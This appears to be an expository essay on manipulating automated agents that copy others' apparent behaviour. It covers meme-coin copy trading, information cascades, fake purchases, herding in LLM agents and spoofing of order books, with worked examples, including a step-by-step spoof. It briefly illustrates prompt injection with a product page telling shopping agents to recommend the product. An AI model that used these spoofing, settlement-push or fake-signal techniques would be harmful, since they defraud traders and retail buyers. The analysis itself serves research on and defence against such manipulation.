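# Manipulating automated agents that copy the apparent behavior of informed actors

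## Learning from what others do, and how it can be staged

Copy trading is the automatic repetition of a chosen account's trades. It is common in the market for meme coins, cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes, where tracking platforms such as GMGN offer it as a one-click service. The user picks a wallet with a profitable record, and a program then copies each purchase and sale the wallet's owner makes. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an honest round works. Somebody launches a coin. Two blocks later (a block is the unit in which the Solana blockchain records transactions, and takes about 0.4 seconds), the admired trader decides that the coin has potential and buys it, and the program buys one block after that. Other traders buy in, the price climbs, the admired trader sells, the program sells one block later, and both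 make money. In a dishonest round, the admired trader launches the coin and buys it within the same block. The program copies the purchase, and its own buying pushes up the price. The trader immediately sells at the higher price, and the copier takes the loss.

The program cannot tell the two rounds apart until it is too late, and the same difficulty arises wherever software treats behavior as a clue. Shopping assistants compare sales figures, coding assistants look at download counts, research tools rank papers by citations, and trading algorithms react to other traders' orders. Each of these is a follower, an automated agent that uses other actors' visible behavior as evidence about something it cannot observe. Informed actors are worth following because their actions reflect knowledge that the follower lacks. *More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets* (Gillison,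 2026) reports that a bot on the prediction market Polymarket made a $200,000 copycat bet on American military action in Iran after a suspected insider had bet on it hours before the strikes of June 2025. But anyone who can perform or fake the behavior a follower relies on can steer that follower.

### What a purchase reveals

Bayes' rule gives the strength of this kind of evidence. Suppose that an item is either good or bad, with even chances beforehand, and that each buyer has a private signal, meaning evidence of the buyer's own that others cannot see. It might come from a trial of the product or from a reading of the company's accounts. The signal is right 70% of the time, whichever way the truth lies, and one buyer's errors have nothing to do with another's. The first buyer has nothing else to go on, and so buys if the signal is good. Such a purchase has probability 0.7 if the item is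 good and 0.3 if it is bad, and a follower that observes it can compute

P(good | purchase) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7.

The follower learns exactly as much from the purchase as it would from seeing the buyer's signal. The odds of "good" against "bad" start at 1. A purchase by someone acting on a good signal multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a bad signal multiplies them by 3/7. A follower that observes one purchase and has a bad signal of its own is therefore back at even odds.

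A second purchase is harder to interpret, because the second buyer has watched the first. A second agent with a good signal certainly buys, but one with a bad signal is at even odds and has to break the tie somehow. If undecided agents follow their own signals, a second purchase can only mean a second good signal, and the odds that the item is good rise to 49/9, or 84.5%. A third agent with a bad private signal then has odds of 49/9 × 3/7 = 7/3, or 70%, in favor of the item, so it does best to buy despite its own signal.

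The probabilities depend on the tie rule. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) let undecided buyers toss a coin. Some second purchases then come from buyers with bad signals, so the probability of a second purchase is 0.85 if the item is good and 0.65 if it is bad. The second purchase is therefore much weaker evidence than the first, but the third agent should still buy. The table gives the chance that the item is good under either rule.

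| What the follower has to go on | Undecided buyers go by their own signal | Undecided buyers toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| One purchase | 70% | 70% |
| One purchase and a bad private signal | 50% | 50% |
| Two purchases | 84.5% | 75.3% |
| Two purchases and a bad private signal | 70% | 56.7% |
| Ten purchases in a row and a bad private signal | 70% | 56.7% |

### Information cascades

Eight more purchases after the first two don't change the odds. The third agent buys whatever its signal, so others learn nothing about that signal from its purchase. The fourth agent then faces the same problem, and so does everyone after it. Economists call this an information cascade, a run of choices that no longer depend on each agent's private signal and so add no information. Herding is the broader term for choosing as others chose instead of by one's own evidence.

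Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, reached the same idea independently and illustrates it with two neighboring restaurants. A hundred people arrive one after another. They all start out believing that restaurant A is more likely to be the better one, by 51% to 49%, and each also has an equally reliable private signal. Ninety-nine of the signals favor B, but the one person whose signal favors A arrives first and goes in. The second person's signal favors B, which cancels the evidence from the first person's choice, so the slight prior advantage of A decides the matter and she goes in too. The third person can learn nothing from her choice, and all hundred end up in A, although their combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own signal, the third would have had good reason to choose B, and the rest would have gone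 there too. Each person who follows the others is acting sensibly, but doing so hides their own signal from the people who arrive later.

Cascades start quickly and are often wrong. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), restates a formula for the chance of ending in the correct cascade when undecided agents toss a coin: p(p + 1) / 2(1 − p + p²), where p is the accuracy of the signals. For p = 0.7 the chance is 75.3%, so about one cascade in four settles on the wrong choice. If undecided agents follow their own signal instead, the failure rate drops to 15.5%. Both failure rates are high compared with the case where agents can also see one another's signals, because a long enough line of agents then becomes almost certain of the truth.

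A follower that doesn't account for imitation does worse. If it treats ten purchases in a row as ten independent judgments, it multiplies the odds by 7/3 ten times and arrives at a probability of 99.98%, when the correct figure is at most 84.5%. Raw popularity counts make this error easy, because a count of ten thousand downloads doesn't show how many of the downloaders were looking at the count.

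A reputation for accuracy lets a cascade start even sooner. If the first buyer's signal is known to be right 75% of the time, and everyone else's 70%, a second agent with a bad signal still puts the chance that the item is good at 56% and buys, so a single purchase starts a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) call such first buyers fashion leaders. The wallets that copy traders seek out and call "smart money" are supposed to be fashion leaders too. Because a small edge in presumed accuracy lets one actor control what everyone after them does, actors have a reason to fake that edge.

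Cascades also break easily. Suppose a tester publishes an unfavorable report on the item, as reliable as one private signal. The odds fall from 49/9 to 7/3, no matter how many agents have imitated since the cascade began. The next agent with a bad signal is then at even odds and follows that signal, so the agents behind it can learn from its refusal.

The theory needs a large qualification when applied to trading, because a share's price responds to each trade, whereas a restaurant does not raise its prices with each guest. For example, a share might be worth a dollar if the company is good and nothing otherwise. After two purchases that dealers know to be informed, its price is about 84.5 cents. A trader with a bad signal values it at 70 cents and sells, so the trader's choice still depends on the private signal and no cascade forms. Avery and Zemsky's result rests on this reasoning, which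 the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues explains. The survey also covers models in which cascades of buying and selling return, for instance where an asset trades rarely and its owners value it differently. In liquid markets, then, deceptive trades work mainly by moving prices and estimates. The model of a crowd locked onto one choice fits better where the price is fixed or zero, as with software downloads, reviews and citations.

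### Three kinds of follower

The agents in these models apply Bayes' rule without error. Real followers reach conclusions in quite different ways, and what a manipulator has to produce depends on those differences.

Some agents apply a fixed copying rule. Examples are the copy-trading program and the momentum trader in *Get Real* (2019), a study of simulated markets. The momentum trader compares the last 20 price observations with the last 50, buys if the recent ones are higher and sells otherwise. The person who chose the wallet or wrote the rule made the inference beforehand. The program estimates nothing and keeps following the rule even when the circumstances that justified it have gone. Because the rule is fixed, anyone who knows it can predict exactly how the program will respond.

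A statistical learner estimates from data how observed behavior relates to outcomes. The standard example in market simulations is the heuristic belief learner. *Get Real* describes it as an agent that keeps a limited history of recent orders, uses it to estimate the probability that an order at a given price would trade, and chooses the price with the highest expected gain. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman compare these learners with "zero intelligence" traders, which ignore other traders' orders. Ignoring those orders makes a trader immune to deception by fake ones but also prevents it from learning from real ones. To influence a learner, a manipulator must produce behavior that resembles what preceded price changes in the learner's data.

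Language models form the newest group. They receive counts and histories as text in their context, the material available to the model when it answers. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which each agent got the titles of 48 unfamiliar songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some runs, agents saw the number of earlier recommendations beside each song at both stages, and every new recommendation raised the count for the next agent. These counts are social proof, evidence of quality drawn from how many others chose or approved something. No programmer specified how much a count of 40 should weigh against dull lyrics. The weight depends on the model's training and the wording of the prompt, and researchers can find it only by experiment. Unlike a fixed rule, a language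 model can also consider whether a count is plausible.

Working systems mix these types. Luo and colleagues, for example, use language models to select the wallets that a copy-trading system should follow.

### The order book

Much of the research on deceiving followers concerns one kind of visible behavior, placing orders on an exchange. An order book is the public list of unfilled offers to buy and sell at stated prices. *A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025) defines the three kinds of message traders send to it. A market order trades immediately at the best available price, a limit order sets a price and waits in the book if nobody will trade at it, and a cancellation withdraws a waiting order. The highest offer to buy is the bid, the lowest offer to sell is the ask, the gap between them is the spread, and the volume waiting at each price is the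 depth. In an example from *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010), a trader sends an order to buy 2,000 Microsoft shares at up to $24.08. The exchange fills 1,700 of them from the waiting offers to sell at or below that price, each at the price its seller had set. The remaining 300 have no seller, so they stay in the book and become the new bid at $24.08, below an ask of $24.09.

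Observers can also learn from waiting orders, which are visible before any trade takes place. If many more shares are waiting on the buying side than on the selling side, it is natural to expect the price to rise, and *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (2015) uses that imbalance to predict the next price movement. But the owner can cancel a waiting order before it is filled, so an order can influence other traders' estimates without leading to a trade. In spoofing, a trader exploits this by placing orders they intend to cancel so that others misjudge supply or demand.

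### What makes a signal staged

All the calculations so far assume that no buyer's payoff depends on what later buyers do, so no buyer has a reason to help or harm them. The 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues states this assumption explicitly. Copy trading violates it because the copied trader profits from the copiers' purchases.

A staged signal is behavior performed, or made to appear, so that followers draw a false inference from it. The definition has two conditions. The actor must act for the sake of the followers' response, and what the followers infer about the origin of the behavior must be false. In the example, a follower multiplies the odds by 7/3 because it takes a purchase to be likelier when the item is good. If the buyer would have bought in either case, the correct multiplier is 1, and the purchase is no evidence at all. Two such purchases at the head of the line are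 enough. A third agent with a bad signal ought to put the chance that the item is good at 30%; it puts it at 70% and buys. If the item is in fact bad, only 30% of agents hold good signals and would have bought on their own evidence, but behind the two staged purchases every one of them buys. (These followers suspect nothing. Poojary and Berry (2020), in *Observational Learning with Fake Agents*, analyze followers that know some purchases to be fake.)

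Either condition can hold without the other. A founder who buys shares in her own company to show confidence she really has is acting for an audience, but the audience's inference is correct. An audience can also draw a false inference that nobody intended. The words "made to appear" cover cases with no real choice behind them, such as a download count inflated by a script, or wash trading, in which someone trades with himself to create the appearance of activity. They also cover Sybil accounts, which are many accounts run by one party that pass for independent actors, even if each purchase they make is real.

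None of this requires anyone to say anything untrue. In a 1969 experiment described in the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, the researchers' confederates stood and stared up at nothing, and crowds gathered to stare with them. When a promoter writes that a coin will triple, readers can discount the claim because the promoter stands to gain. They tend not to discount behavior in the same way, because people usually act for their own reasons. The 1992 paper even suggests that actions may be the most credible form of information. Some manipulation combines statements with staged behavior, as with the bots that Luo and colleagues found posting hype about meme coins. Each post is worthless as a statement, but together the posts form a staged signal, the appearance that many separate people are excited.

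Staging also differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will process, such as a line on a product page telling shopping agents to recommend the product. An inflated sales figure on the same page contains no instructions and works if the model treats it as accurate. Defenses that make agents ignore instructions on web pages therefore don't protect them from staging.

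Corrupting a follower's training data changes the follower itself, so that it misjudges even genuine behavior, whereas a staged signal changes only the evidence it sees. The distinction is less clear for a statistical learner that keeps refitting to recent data. A fake order that misleads it in the morning is part of its training set by the afternoon, so the same order can be both a staged signal and corrupted training data.

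An honest action can mislead as badly as a staged one. In Banerjee's example, the first diner sends ninety-nine people to the wrong restaurant in good faith. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites evidence that patients refuse good kidneys for transplant because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused. The patient goes without a kidney whether or not the earlier refusals were sincere, but their sincerity matters considerably to the designer of a follower. The rate of honest errors doesn't depend on how much followers trust what they see, so past data can reveal it. Staged signals become more frequent as followers grow more trusting, because trust makes staging worthwhile, so a rate measured before anyone was trying to exploit the follower will be too low afterwards.

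### Hard cases

A real purchase can still be staged. Publishing Trends' *How Business Books Can Be Dirty Business* (2000) recounts a *Business Week* investigation which found that two management consultants paid at least $250,000 for recruited buyers to pick up at least 10,000 copies of the consultants' book, *The Discipline of Market Leaders*, at key shops. They reportedly spread bulk orders for another 30,000 to 40,000 copies across many bookstores so that no single retailer would become suspicious. In return they got the label "national bestseller" and the speaking fees of $30,000 a time that came with it. The sales were real, but readers of a bestseller list assume that thousands of separate people wanted the book, which was false in this case. Although the book kept selling for years, those readers had still been misled about who had bought it and why.

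A paid but truthful review sends two signals, one through its text and one by adding to the number of reviews. If the reviewer tried the product, reported accurately and would have condemned a bad one, the text is as reliable as the follower assumes, and payment does not make it staged. The number of reviews can still mislead. A follower that takes fifty reviews as a sign that fifty customers cared enough to write is wrong if the seller commissioned forty of them. A follower is also misled if it sees only favorable reviews because the seller suppressed the rest. Disclosure removes the falsity. By 2000, *The New York Times* was printing a dagger beside business books for which shops had reported bulk orders, so readers who knew what the dagger meant could adjust for them.

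An informed trader who first trades the wrong way is a harder case, because the follower is right that she knows something. Suppose a trader knows that a share is too cheap. She sells a little, followers conclude that bad news is coming and sell as well, and she then buys a larger amount at the lower price. Her first sale is staged, even though it was real and she risked a loss on it. It is also worse for followers than a purchase that carries no information. Such a sale is more likely when the share is underpriced, so followers should raise their estimate of its value, but they lower it instead. They would have done better to ignore the sale. If the same trader sells the same shares to pay a tax bill, she may mislead the same followers, but she is acting honestly.

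A cancelled order is a staged signal only if its owner already intended to cancel it when placing it, no matter how many traders it misled. American futures law, as the regulator CFTC (2013) quotes it, defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. The regulator's guidance, reproduced in a court document in *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher et al*, excludes merely reckless trading and cancellations that form part of a good-faith attempt to trade. The exclusion for good-faith cancellations is necessary because they are common. *Survival Models for the Duration of Bid-Ask Spread Deviations* (2014) notes that some algorithms cancel large numbers of orders because they are chasing a moving price, and the simulated market maker in *Get Real* begins each round by withdrawing its outstanding orders. A follower cannot observe the owner's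 intent, though, and a high rate of cancellation is weak evidence that the intent was bad.

In *Spoofing and Manipulating*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) model a learning algorithm that trades through an order book and find that it can learn to manipulate the book unintentionally. The manipulation lies in the sequence of orders, none of which is manipulative on its own. They judge that conditions on the Nasdaq exchange favor such learning. A rule about intent to cancel fits this case badly, because the programmer wanted profit and may never have thought of deceiving anyone. But the words "so that" in the definition of a staged signal can be read more loosely, as referring to why the behavior persists. On that reading, a sequence of orders is staged if the algorithm keeps repeating it because other traders' mistaken reactions make it profitable, whether or not any person planned it.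 It is not staged if it would be just as profitable with nobody watching.

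## Whether agents that expect fakes can still be fooled

An optimist might expect staging to defeat itself. The argument has four steps:

1. Followers know that some of the behavior they see is fake.
2. They therefore give each observed action less weight.
3. At that lower weight, staged behavior no longer moves followers far enough to repay its cost.
4. Manipulators give up.

If manipulators gave up because followers discounted what they saw, followers would no longer have a reason to discount it, and staging would become profitable again. Some staging must therefore remain, unless it costs too much to be profitable even against trusting followers. How much harm it does depends on what discounting can achieve. Researchers have studied this with idealized followers that reason perfectly and know exactly how common the fakes are.

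### Discounting purchases that may be fake

Poojary and Berry add fakes to the cascade model described earlier. Each participant is a fake with probability e, and a fake always adds a "buy" to the record that later participants see. The others have private signals of accuracy p and follow them when the evidence is evenly balanced.

A genuine participant facing a good product gets a good signal with probability p. An entry in a good product's record is therefore a purchase with probability a = p + (1 − p)e. An entry in a bad product's record is a refusal with probability b = p(1 − e), because only a genuine participant with a correct signal refuses it. Each purchase multiplies the odds that the product is good by a/(1 − b). Without fakes the multiplier would be p/(1 − p). Since multipliers combine by multiplication, their logarithms add, and the ratio of the two logarithms is the discount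 weight, the fraction of its normal weight that a purchase keeps:

w = log(a/(1 − b)) / log(p/(1 − p))

If p is 0.7 and 10% of participants are fakes, a purchase multiplies the odds by 0.73/0.37, or 1.97, instead of 2.33. The discount weight is therefore 0.80. Refusals keep their full weight because fakes never refuse.

A follower can sum up the whole record in one score. It starts at zero, rises by w with each purchase and falls by 1 with each refusal, and the follower's own signal counts for 1 in either direction. While the score is between −1 and 1, private signals decide what genuine participants do, so the score follows a random walk, moving by chance steps. Above 1, even a participant with a bad signal buys, which starts a buying cascade. Below −1, every genuine participant refuses. In either case the score stops changing.

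For a bad product with p = 0.7 and no fakes, a purchase has probability 0.3 and a false buying cascade has probability 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²), or about 0.155. As the share of fakes grows, purchases become more frequent but count for less. At e = 0.314, the discount weight reaches one half, and the probability u that the next entry is a purchase has risen to 0.52. Just below that share, two purchases in a row are enough to start a cascade. One refusal among three entries, which can occur in two orders, returns the score to about zero, and two refusals rule out a false cascade. The probability S of a false cascade therefore satisfies S = u² + 2(1 − u)u²S, which gives 0.365. Just above that share, two purchases no longer raise the score above 1, so a cascade needs three in a row from the start, and the probability drops to 0.215.

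The table gives the chance that a product sets off a buying cascade, worked out from these equations.

| Share of fakes | Discount weight | Bad product, followers discount | Bad product, followers ignore fakes | Good product, followers discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 15.5% | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| 10% | 0.80 | 22.0% | 25.6% | 79.4% |
| Just under 31.4% | 0.50 | 36.5% | 54.0% | 85.2% |
| Just over 31.4% | 0.50 | 21.5% | 54.0% | 76.5% |
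| Close to 100% | Close to 0 | 34.2% | Close to 100% | 79.8% |

Discounting helps a good deal. Near e = 0.314, followers that don't allow for fakes fall for a bad product 54% of the time. Averaged over good and bad products, they make mistakes 30% of the time, which is no better than relying only on their own signals. Followers that discount make fewer mistakes than that at every share of fakes in the table. But they still do worse than they would without fakes, because discounting corrects what a purchase means on average but can't recover the information that the fakes have diluted. A bad product with just under 31% fakes is more than twice as likely to catch on as one in a market without any.

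A very small share of fake purchases backfires when agents expect it. With no fakes, one purchase and one refusal cancel exactly. If agents give purchases even slightly less weight to allow for fakes, the same pair leaves the score just below zero, and one more refusal starts a cascade against the product. The chance of a false buying cascade therefore drops immediately from 15.5% to 13.8%, and fakes help a bad product only when their share exceeds about 2.3%.

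The sudden drops depend on the simplifying assumption that every genuine participant has a signal of the same strength, so they all change their behavior at the same score. A more varied population would change gradually. An extension in *Markovian Analysis of Information Cascades with Fake Agents* (Han, 2024) adds fakes that always refuse, which makes the drops smaller and generally makes a bad product less likely to catch on.

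### Misjudging the share of fakes

All these figures assume that followers know e, the share of participants who are fakes. If they believe it is 10% when it is really 31%, they give each purchase a weight of 0.80 instead of 0.50, and a bad product catches on 45% of the time. They lose about half of their protection even though they know about fakes and discount for them. If they instead expect slightly more than 31.4% fakes and there are none, a good product catches on only 56% of the time instead of 84.5%. A real agent would have to estimate e, for instance from purchases it can verify later, while manipulators try to keep the estimate low.

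Poojary and Berry also assume that fakes appear at the same rate for good and bad products, but sellers of bad products may well use more of them. If fakes make up 57% of the entries in a bad product's record and none of those in a good product's, an entry in either record has a 70% chance of being a purchase, so purchases carry no information about quality. A follower that knows this ignores them and relies on its own signal. It loses everything it could have learned from genuine buyers, though it is not deceived in any ordinary sense.

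### A market maker that knows about spoofing

*Spoofing in Equilibrium* (Williams and Skrzypacz, 2021) considers a market maker, a dealer that stands ready to buy and sell at prices it quotes. Spoofing works against this dealer even though it knows how common spoofing is and draws every correct inference.

In the model, an asset is worth either 1 or −1, with equal probability. Traders come to the market maker one at a time. A share α of them know the value, and the rest buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as a need for cash. Most traders come once, and with probability β they cancel their order for an honest reason. Others can come twice in a row unrecognized, which lets them place an order, cancel it and then trade in the opposite direction. Competition forces the market maker to price the asset at its expected value, given everything it has seen.

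A trader who buys without spoofing pays α. With probability α the buyer is informed and the asset is worth 1, and otherwise the purchase reveals nothing and the asset is worth 0 on average. A spoofer places a sell order, cancels it and then buys. The market maker considers two explanations for this sequence. If one spoofer placed both orders, the asset is worth α on average, as after any single purchase. If an ordinary seller canceled honestly and a different trader is now buying, the two orders offset each other as evidence and the average value is 0. The price is therefore α multiplied by the probability that a spoofer placed both orders. Unless the market maker is certain of that, the spoofer pays less than an honest buyer would.

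Williams and Skrzypacz illustrate the model with 70% of traders informed, 30% able to spoof and an honest cancellation rate of 60%. With these values a direct purchase costs 0.70 and a purchase after a fake sale costs 0.52. The market maker correctly estimates a 74% chance that it is dealing with a spoofer, but still lowers its price.

The follower sells too cheaply to spoofers, but it overcharges ordinary buyers who arrive after an honest cancellation and pay 0.52 for something worth 0 on average. Its gains and losses balance. A follower can thus be right on average and lose nothing while a manipulator uses it to take money from others who trade at its prices.

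Honest cancellations make the deception possible. If nobody canceled honestly, a canceled sale followed by a purchase could only come from a spoofer, so the market maker would charge the full α and spoofing would gain nothing. The market supports more spoofing when honest traders cancel more often. Williams and Skrzypacz (2022), in slides also titled *Spoofing in Equilibrium*, describe high-frequency traders as canceling 90% of their orders. These traders can therefore attract spoofers without manipulating anything themselves.

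To find out how many traders spoof, Williams and Skrzypacz add an expected penalty k, the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Each additional spoofer makes the market maker more suspicious and reduces the gain for all of them, so traders take up spoofing until the gain has fallen to k. If λ is the share of traders able to spoof, the share that does so is

β(1 − λ)(α − k)(1 − α²) / 2k

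as long as this lies between 0 and λ. Suppose that β is 0.6, λ is 0.3 and k is 0.2. About 10% of traders spoof when 30% are informed, 27% when 65% are informed, and 14% when 90% are. With few informed traders, orders carry little information, so a fake one barely moves the price. With many, a sale followed by a purchase looks suspicious, because two informed traders would never disagree. Spoofing is therefore most common at an intermediate share.

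The model leaves out the waiting orders in a real order book and lets traders cancel orders without risk. Spoofing also survives in equilibrium in simulations with a full order book and traders that learn from it.

Manipulators can fool rational observers with real trades as well as with spoofing. Williams and Skrzypacz summarize two earlier models of this. In Allen and Gale (1992), good news comes out later than bad news. An uninformed trader buys heavily, as if good news were on the way, and sells before the market learns that there is none. In Chakraborty and Yılmaz (2004), an informed trader first trades against her own information at a loss, then earns the money back if enough rounds of trading remain. A canceled order achieves a similar effect without the initial loss.

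### When staging pays

What these cases have in common is a condition for profit. Staging pays if

followers' response × manipulator's exposure > cost of staging + expected penalty

Followers who expect fakes discount a staged signal, which reduces their response, meaning how far the signal still moves them. The manipulator's gain also depends on the exposure, which is the amount gained per unit of that movement. The manipulator often chooses the exposure, so a large enough position can make up for a heavy discount.

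A manipulator's exposure can also lie outside the market where the staging takes place. Polymarket offers a contract that pays $1 if bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is no lower than at the start. Someone who holds the contract can buy bitcoin in the last few seconds to try to lift the price to at least its starting level. The contract's settlement rule is a very simple follower, since it takes the price at a given moment as bitcoin's value, whatever caused it. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) model a bitcoin market maker that expects such pushes and responds less to late purchases. With their illustrative values, a push after an unfavorable price movement costs 0.27 and raises the expected payoff of a $1 contract from 0 to 0.37. The manipulator preserves this margin by entering only about 4% of the time, because the market maker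 would discount more frequent pushes further. Ordinary buyers pay 50 cents for a contract that now pays out with probability 0.47.

The trading data fit this account. After the five-minute contract opened in February 2026, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds before settlement. The rise was 3.9 times as large in windows where the outcome was nearly even as in other windows. About a quarter of the price movement in those nearly even windows reversed within ten seconds, whereas a move caused by real news would not reverse this way. Dai and colleagues label the 10% of windows with the most unusual late order flow as manipulated. When late trading in those windows went against a side that the market had given a 90–100% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. They identify 821 accounts that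 made $8.2 million from manipulated windows in about two months, mostly at the expense of retail traders.

In August 2026 Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, soon taken over the final minute. A ten-second push then cost as much as before but moved the settlement price only a sixth as far. Under the profit condition, pushes should have stopped being profitable, and they did. In the 79 days before the change, 921 accounts had made $7.4 million from manipulated windows. In the 79 days after it, they made $8,000. That comparison overstates the effect somewhat, because Dai and colleagues identify manipulators by their profits, and traders who had merely been lucky would have earned less later anyway. Better evidence, because it doesn't depend on who made money, is that late pushes against the favored side no longer succeeded more often than chance movements in normal windows.

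The condition applies to fake purchases as well. Suppose that a seller earns $100,000 if a bad product catches on, and that followers expect just under 31% fakes, the usual share on the site. The product has a 10% chance of catching on without fakes and a 36.5% chance with the usual share, so the fakes are worth about $26,000 to the seller. They would be worth about $38,000 if followers did not account for fakes, so discounting removes only about a third of the reward. The seller still profits if the fakes and the risk of punishment together cost less than $26,000. Honest sellers also have a reason to use fakes when followers expect them. On the same site, a good product catches on 69% of the time without fakes, and its seller could raise that to 85% by using them.

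### Whether informed traders undo the damage

The strongest counterargument comes from markets with prices. A manipulator who pushes a price away from the truth has to buy too high or sell too low, and anyone who knows better can profit by taking the other side. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adapts the economist Albert Kyle's standard model, in which informed traders hide among others who trade for unrelated reasons. It adds a manipulator who wants the price to reach a target that other traders don't know exactly. In this model, the average target has no effect on the price, and greater uncertainty about the target can even make prices more accurate on average, because it raises the returns to informed trading.

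The blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* offers the intuition that a manipulator's trades are noise, because they have no connection with the asset's value, and that noise attracts informed traders who profit from it. The post also distinguishes between how a manipulator's purchase affects the price if everyone else carries on as before and what happens once others anticipate manipulators and adjust. The claim about accuracy concerns the market after this adjustment.

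This argument shows that manipulation need not make prices worse, but it applies only when someone can profit by opposing the manipulator. Nobody can take the other side of an order that is canceled before it trades, and skeptics of a false download count have nothing to sell. The argument also requires informed traders to arrive in time. Dai and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that manipulation makes the bitcoin price less informative. In their model, the supply of informed traders is fixed, and the manipulator takes an informed trader's place just before settlement. Those assumptions seem reasonable for the last ten seconds of a five-minute contract but would be a poor fit for an election market that stays open for a year.

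Huang and Shoham's *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* analyzes a manipulator who cares only about raising the predicted probability, not about trading losses. In equilibrium, this manipulator pretends to have received one of the most favorable signals and varies which one.

Laboratory results differ on whether manipulators can mislead observers who forecast from market prices. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues gave some traders an incentive to influence outside observers' forecasts. Those traders tried to manipulate the market, but the forecasts became no less accurate. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, found that single-minded manipulators with plenty of money could destroy the information in prices and mislead forecasters. This difference would be expected if correcting prices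 depends on whether honest traders can afford to trade against the manipulators.

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested how markets correct manipulated prices in a field experiment. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they placed bets on Manifold, a platform where users could convert play money into donations to charity. They randomly divided 817 markets into three groups, raised the price by 5 percentage points in one, lowered it by 5 in another and left the third alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and again after 60 days.

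The bets opened a gap of about 10 points between the markets whose prices they raised and those whose prices they lowered. Traders had undone 25% of the gap after a week, 31% after 30 days and 44% after 60. In a week, markets with at least the median number of traders reversed 33% of the change, compared with 17% for markets with fewer. The figure was 47% for markets whose question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus and 23% for the rest, although that difference is only weakly significant. Programs looking for mispriced markets did much of the trading on Manifold, but they did not restore the prices either.

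A follow-up experiment used bets to move prices by 4 points in 110 markets whose currency could be exchange for dollars. The bets cost $15.72 on average. Prices again partly reverted. They appeared to do so faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure. The gap remained on every day for which Rasooly and Rozzi had data.

These results contradict the view that traders quickly erase a manipulator's effect. They bear less directly on the claim about accuracy, because nobody had warned the traders to expect manipulators, and a single surprise bet cannot draw in informed traders who prepare for such bets. Traders also had very little to gain from correcting the prices. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets in which a 5-point change would have cost more than 200 units of play money, worth $2 in donations. More than half of the markets had seen no trading in the previous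 24 hours, and in the rest, traders reversed 51% of the change within a week. The effect therefore lasted partly because traders neglected these markets. Even so, a manipulator can mislead a program that reads such a price as a probability for two months, at a cost of a dollar or two.

Disagreement among bettors probably matters too. Rasooly and Rozzi contrast their results with an experiment by Camerer (1998), who placed large bets on randomly chosen racehorses and canceled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that racetrack bettors, who see many similar races, largely agree on what the odds should be, so they don't change their minds when they see unusual odds.

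Prices recover from manipulation only if traders have opinions of their own. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, traders who form their beliefs independently undo about 40% of a manipulator's change, while traders who adopt the market price as their belief undo none of it. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates an election market in which one very rich bettor has a biased view. The bettor moves the price roughly in proportion to its share of the market's money, and the distortion is larger and lasts longer when other bettors herd toward the market price or learn slowly. An automated trader that takes its probabilities from the market therefore does nothing to resist manipulation, even though it adds money to the market.

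## Spoofing: fake orders aimed at trading algorithms

Order books show unusually clearly how a staged signal affects an automated follower, because exchanges time-stamp every order and, in a simulated market, researchers know the exact formula the follower uses.

### One spoof, step by step

Wang and Wellman illustrate spoofing with the order book below. Without the fake order, the visible buy orders total 32 shares and the sell orders total 47.

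| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $101.12 | 4 |
| Sell | $101.10 | 15 |
| Sell | $101.04 | 20 |
| Sell | $101.03 | 8 |
| Buy | $101.01 | 3 |
| Buy (fake) | $101.00 | 200 |
| Buy | $100.99 | 11 |
| Buy | $100.98 | 18 |

Suppose the manipulator wants to sell three shares. It could sell them immediately for $101.01 each, the highest current bid. Instead it asks for $101.02, just below the cheapest competing offer, and places the fake order to buy 200 shares at $101.00. The book now shows orders to buy 232 shares and sell 50. A program that predicts rising prices from such an imbalance buys the three shares at $101.02. The manipulator then cancels the fake order.

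The manipulator has gained one cent per share at little risk, because anyone who wanted to sell would have traded first with the real order at $101.01. Only someone selling more than three shares before the cancellation would have forced the manipulator to buy at $101.00. These small gains add up when the manipulator trades larger quantities and repeats the scheme often. In an example that Wang and Wellman take from a 2013 notice by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a trader allegedly spoofed in both directions within 0.6 seconds, using fake sell orders to lower the price before buying and then fake buy orders to raise it before reselling.

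### The ban and two cases

A fake order that never trades costs almost nothing, so the expected penalty is the main thing that can make spoofing unprofitable. The Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform signed in July 2010, was the first law to ban spoofing explicitly. Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023), in *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, note that the ban covers commodity futures, while other parts of the Act strengthened the general rules against manipulating securities.

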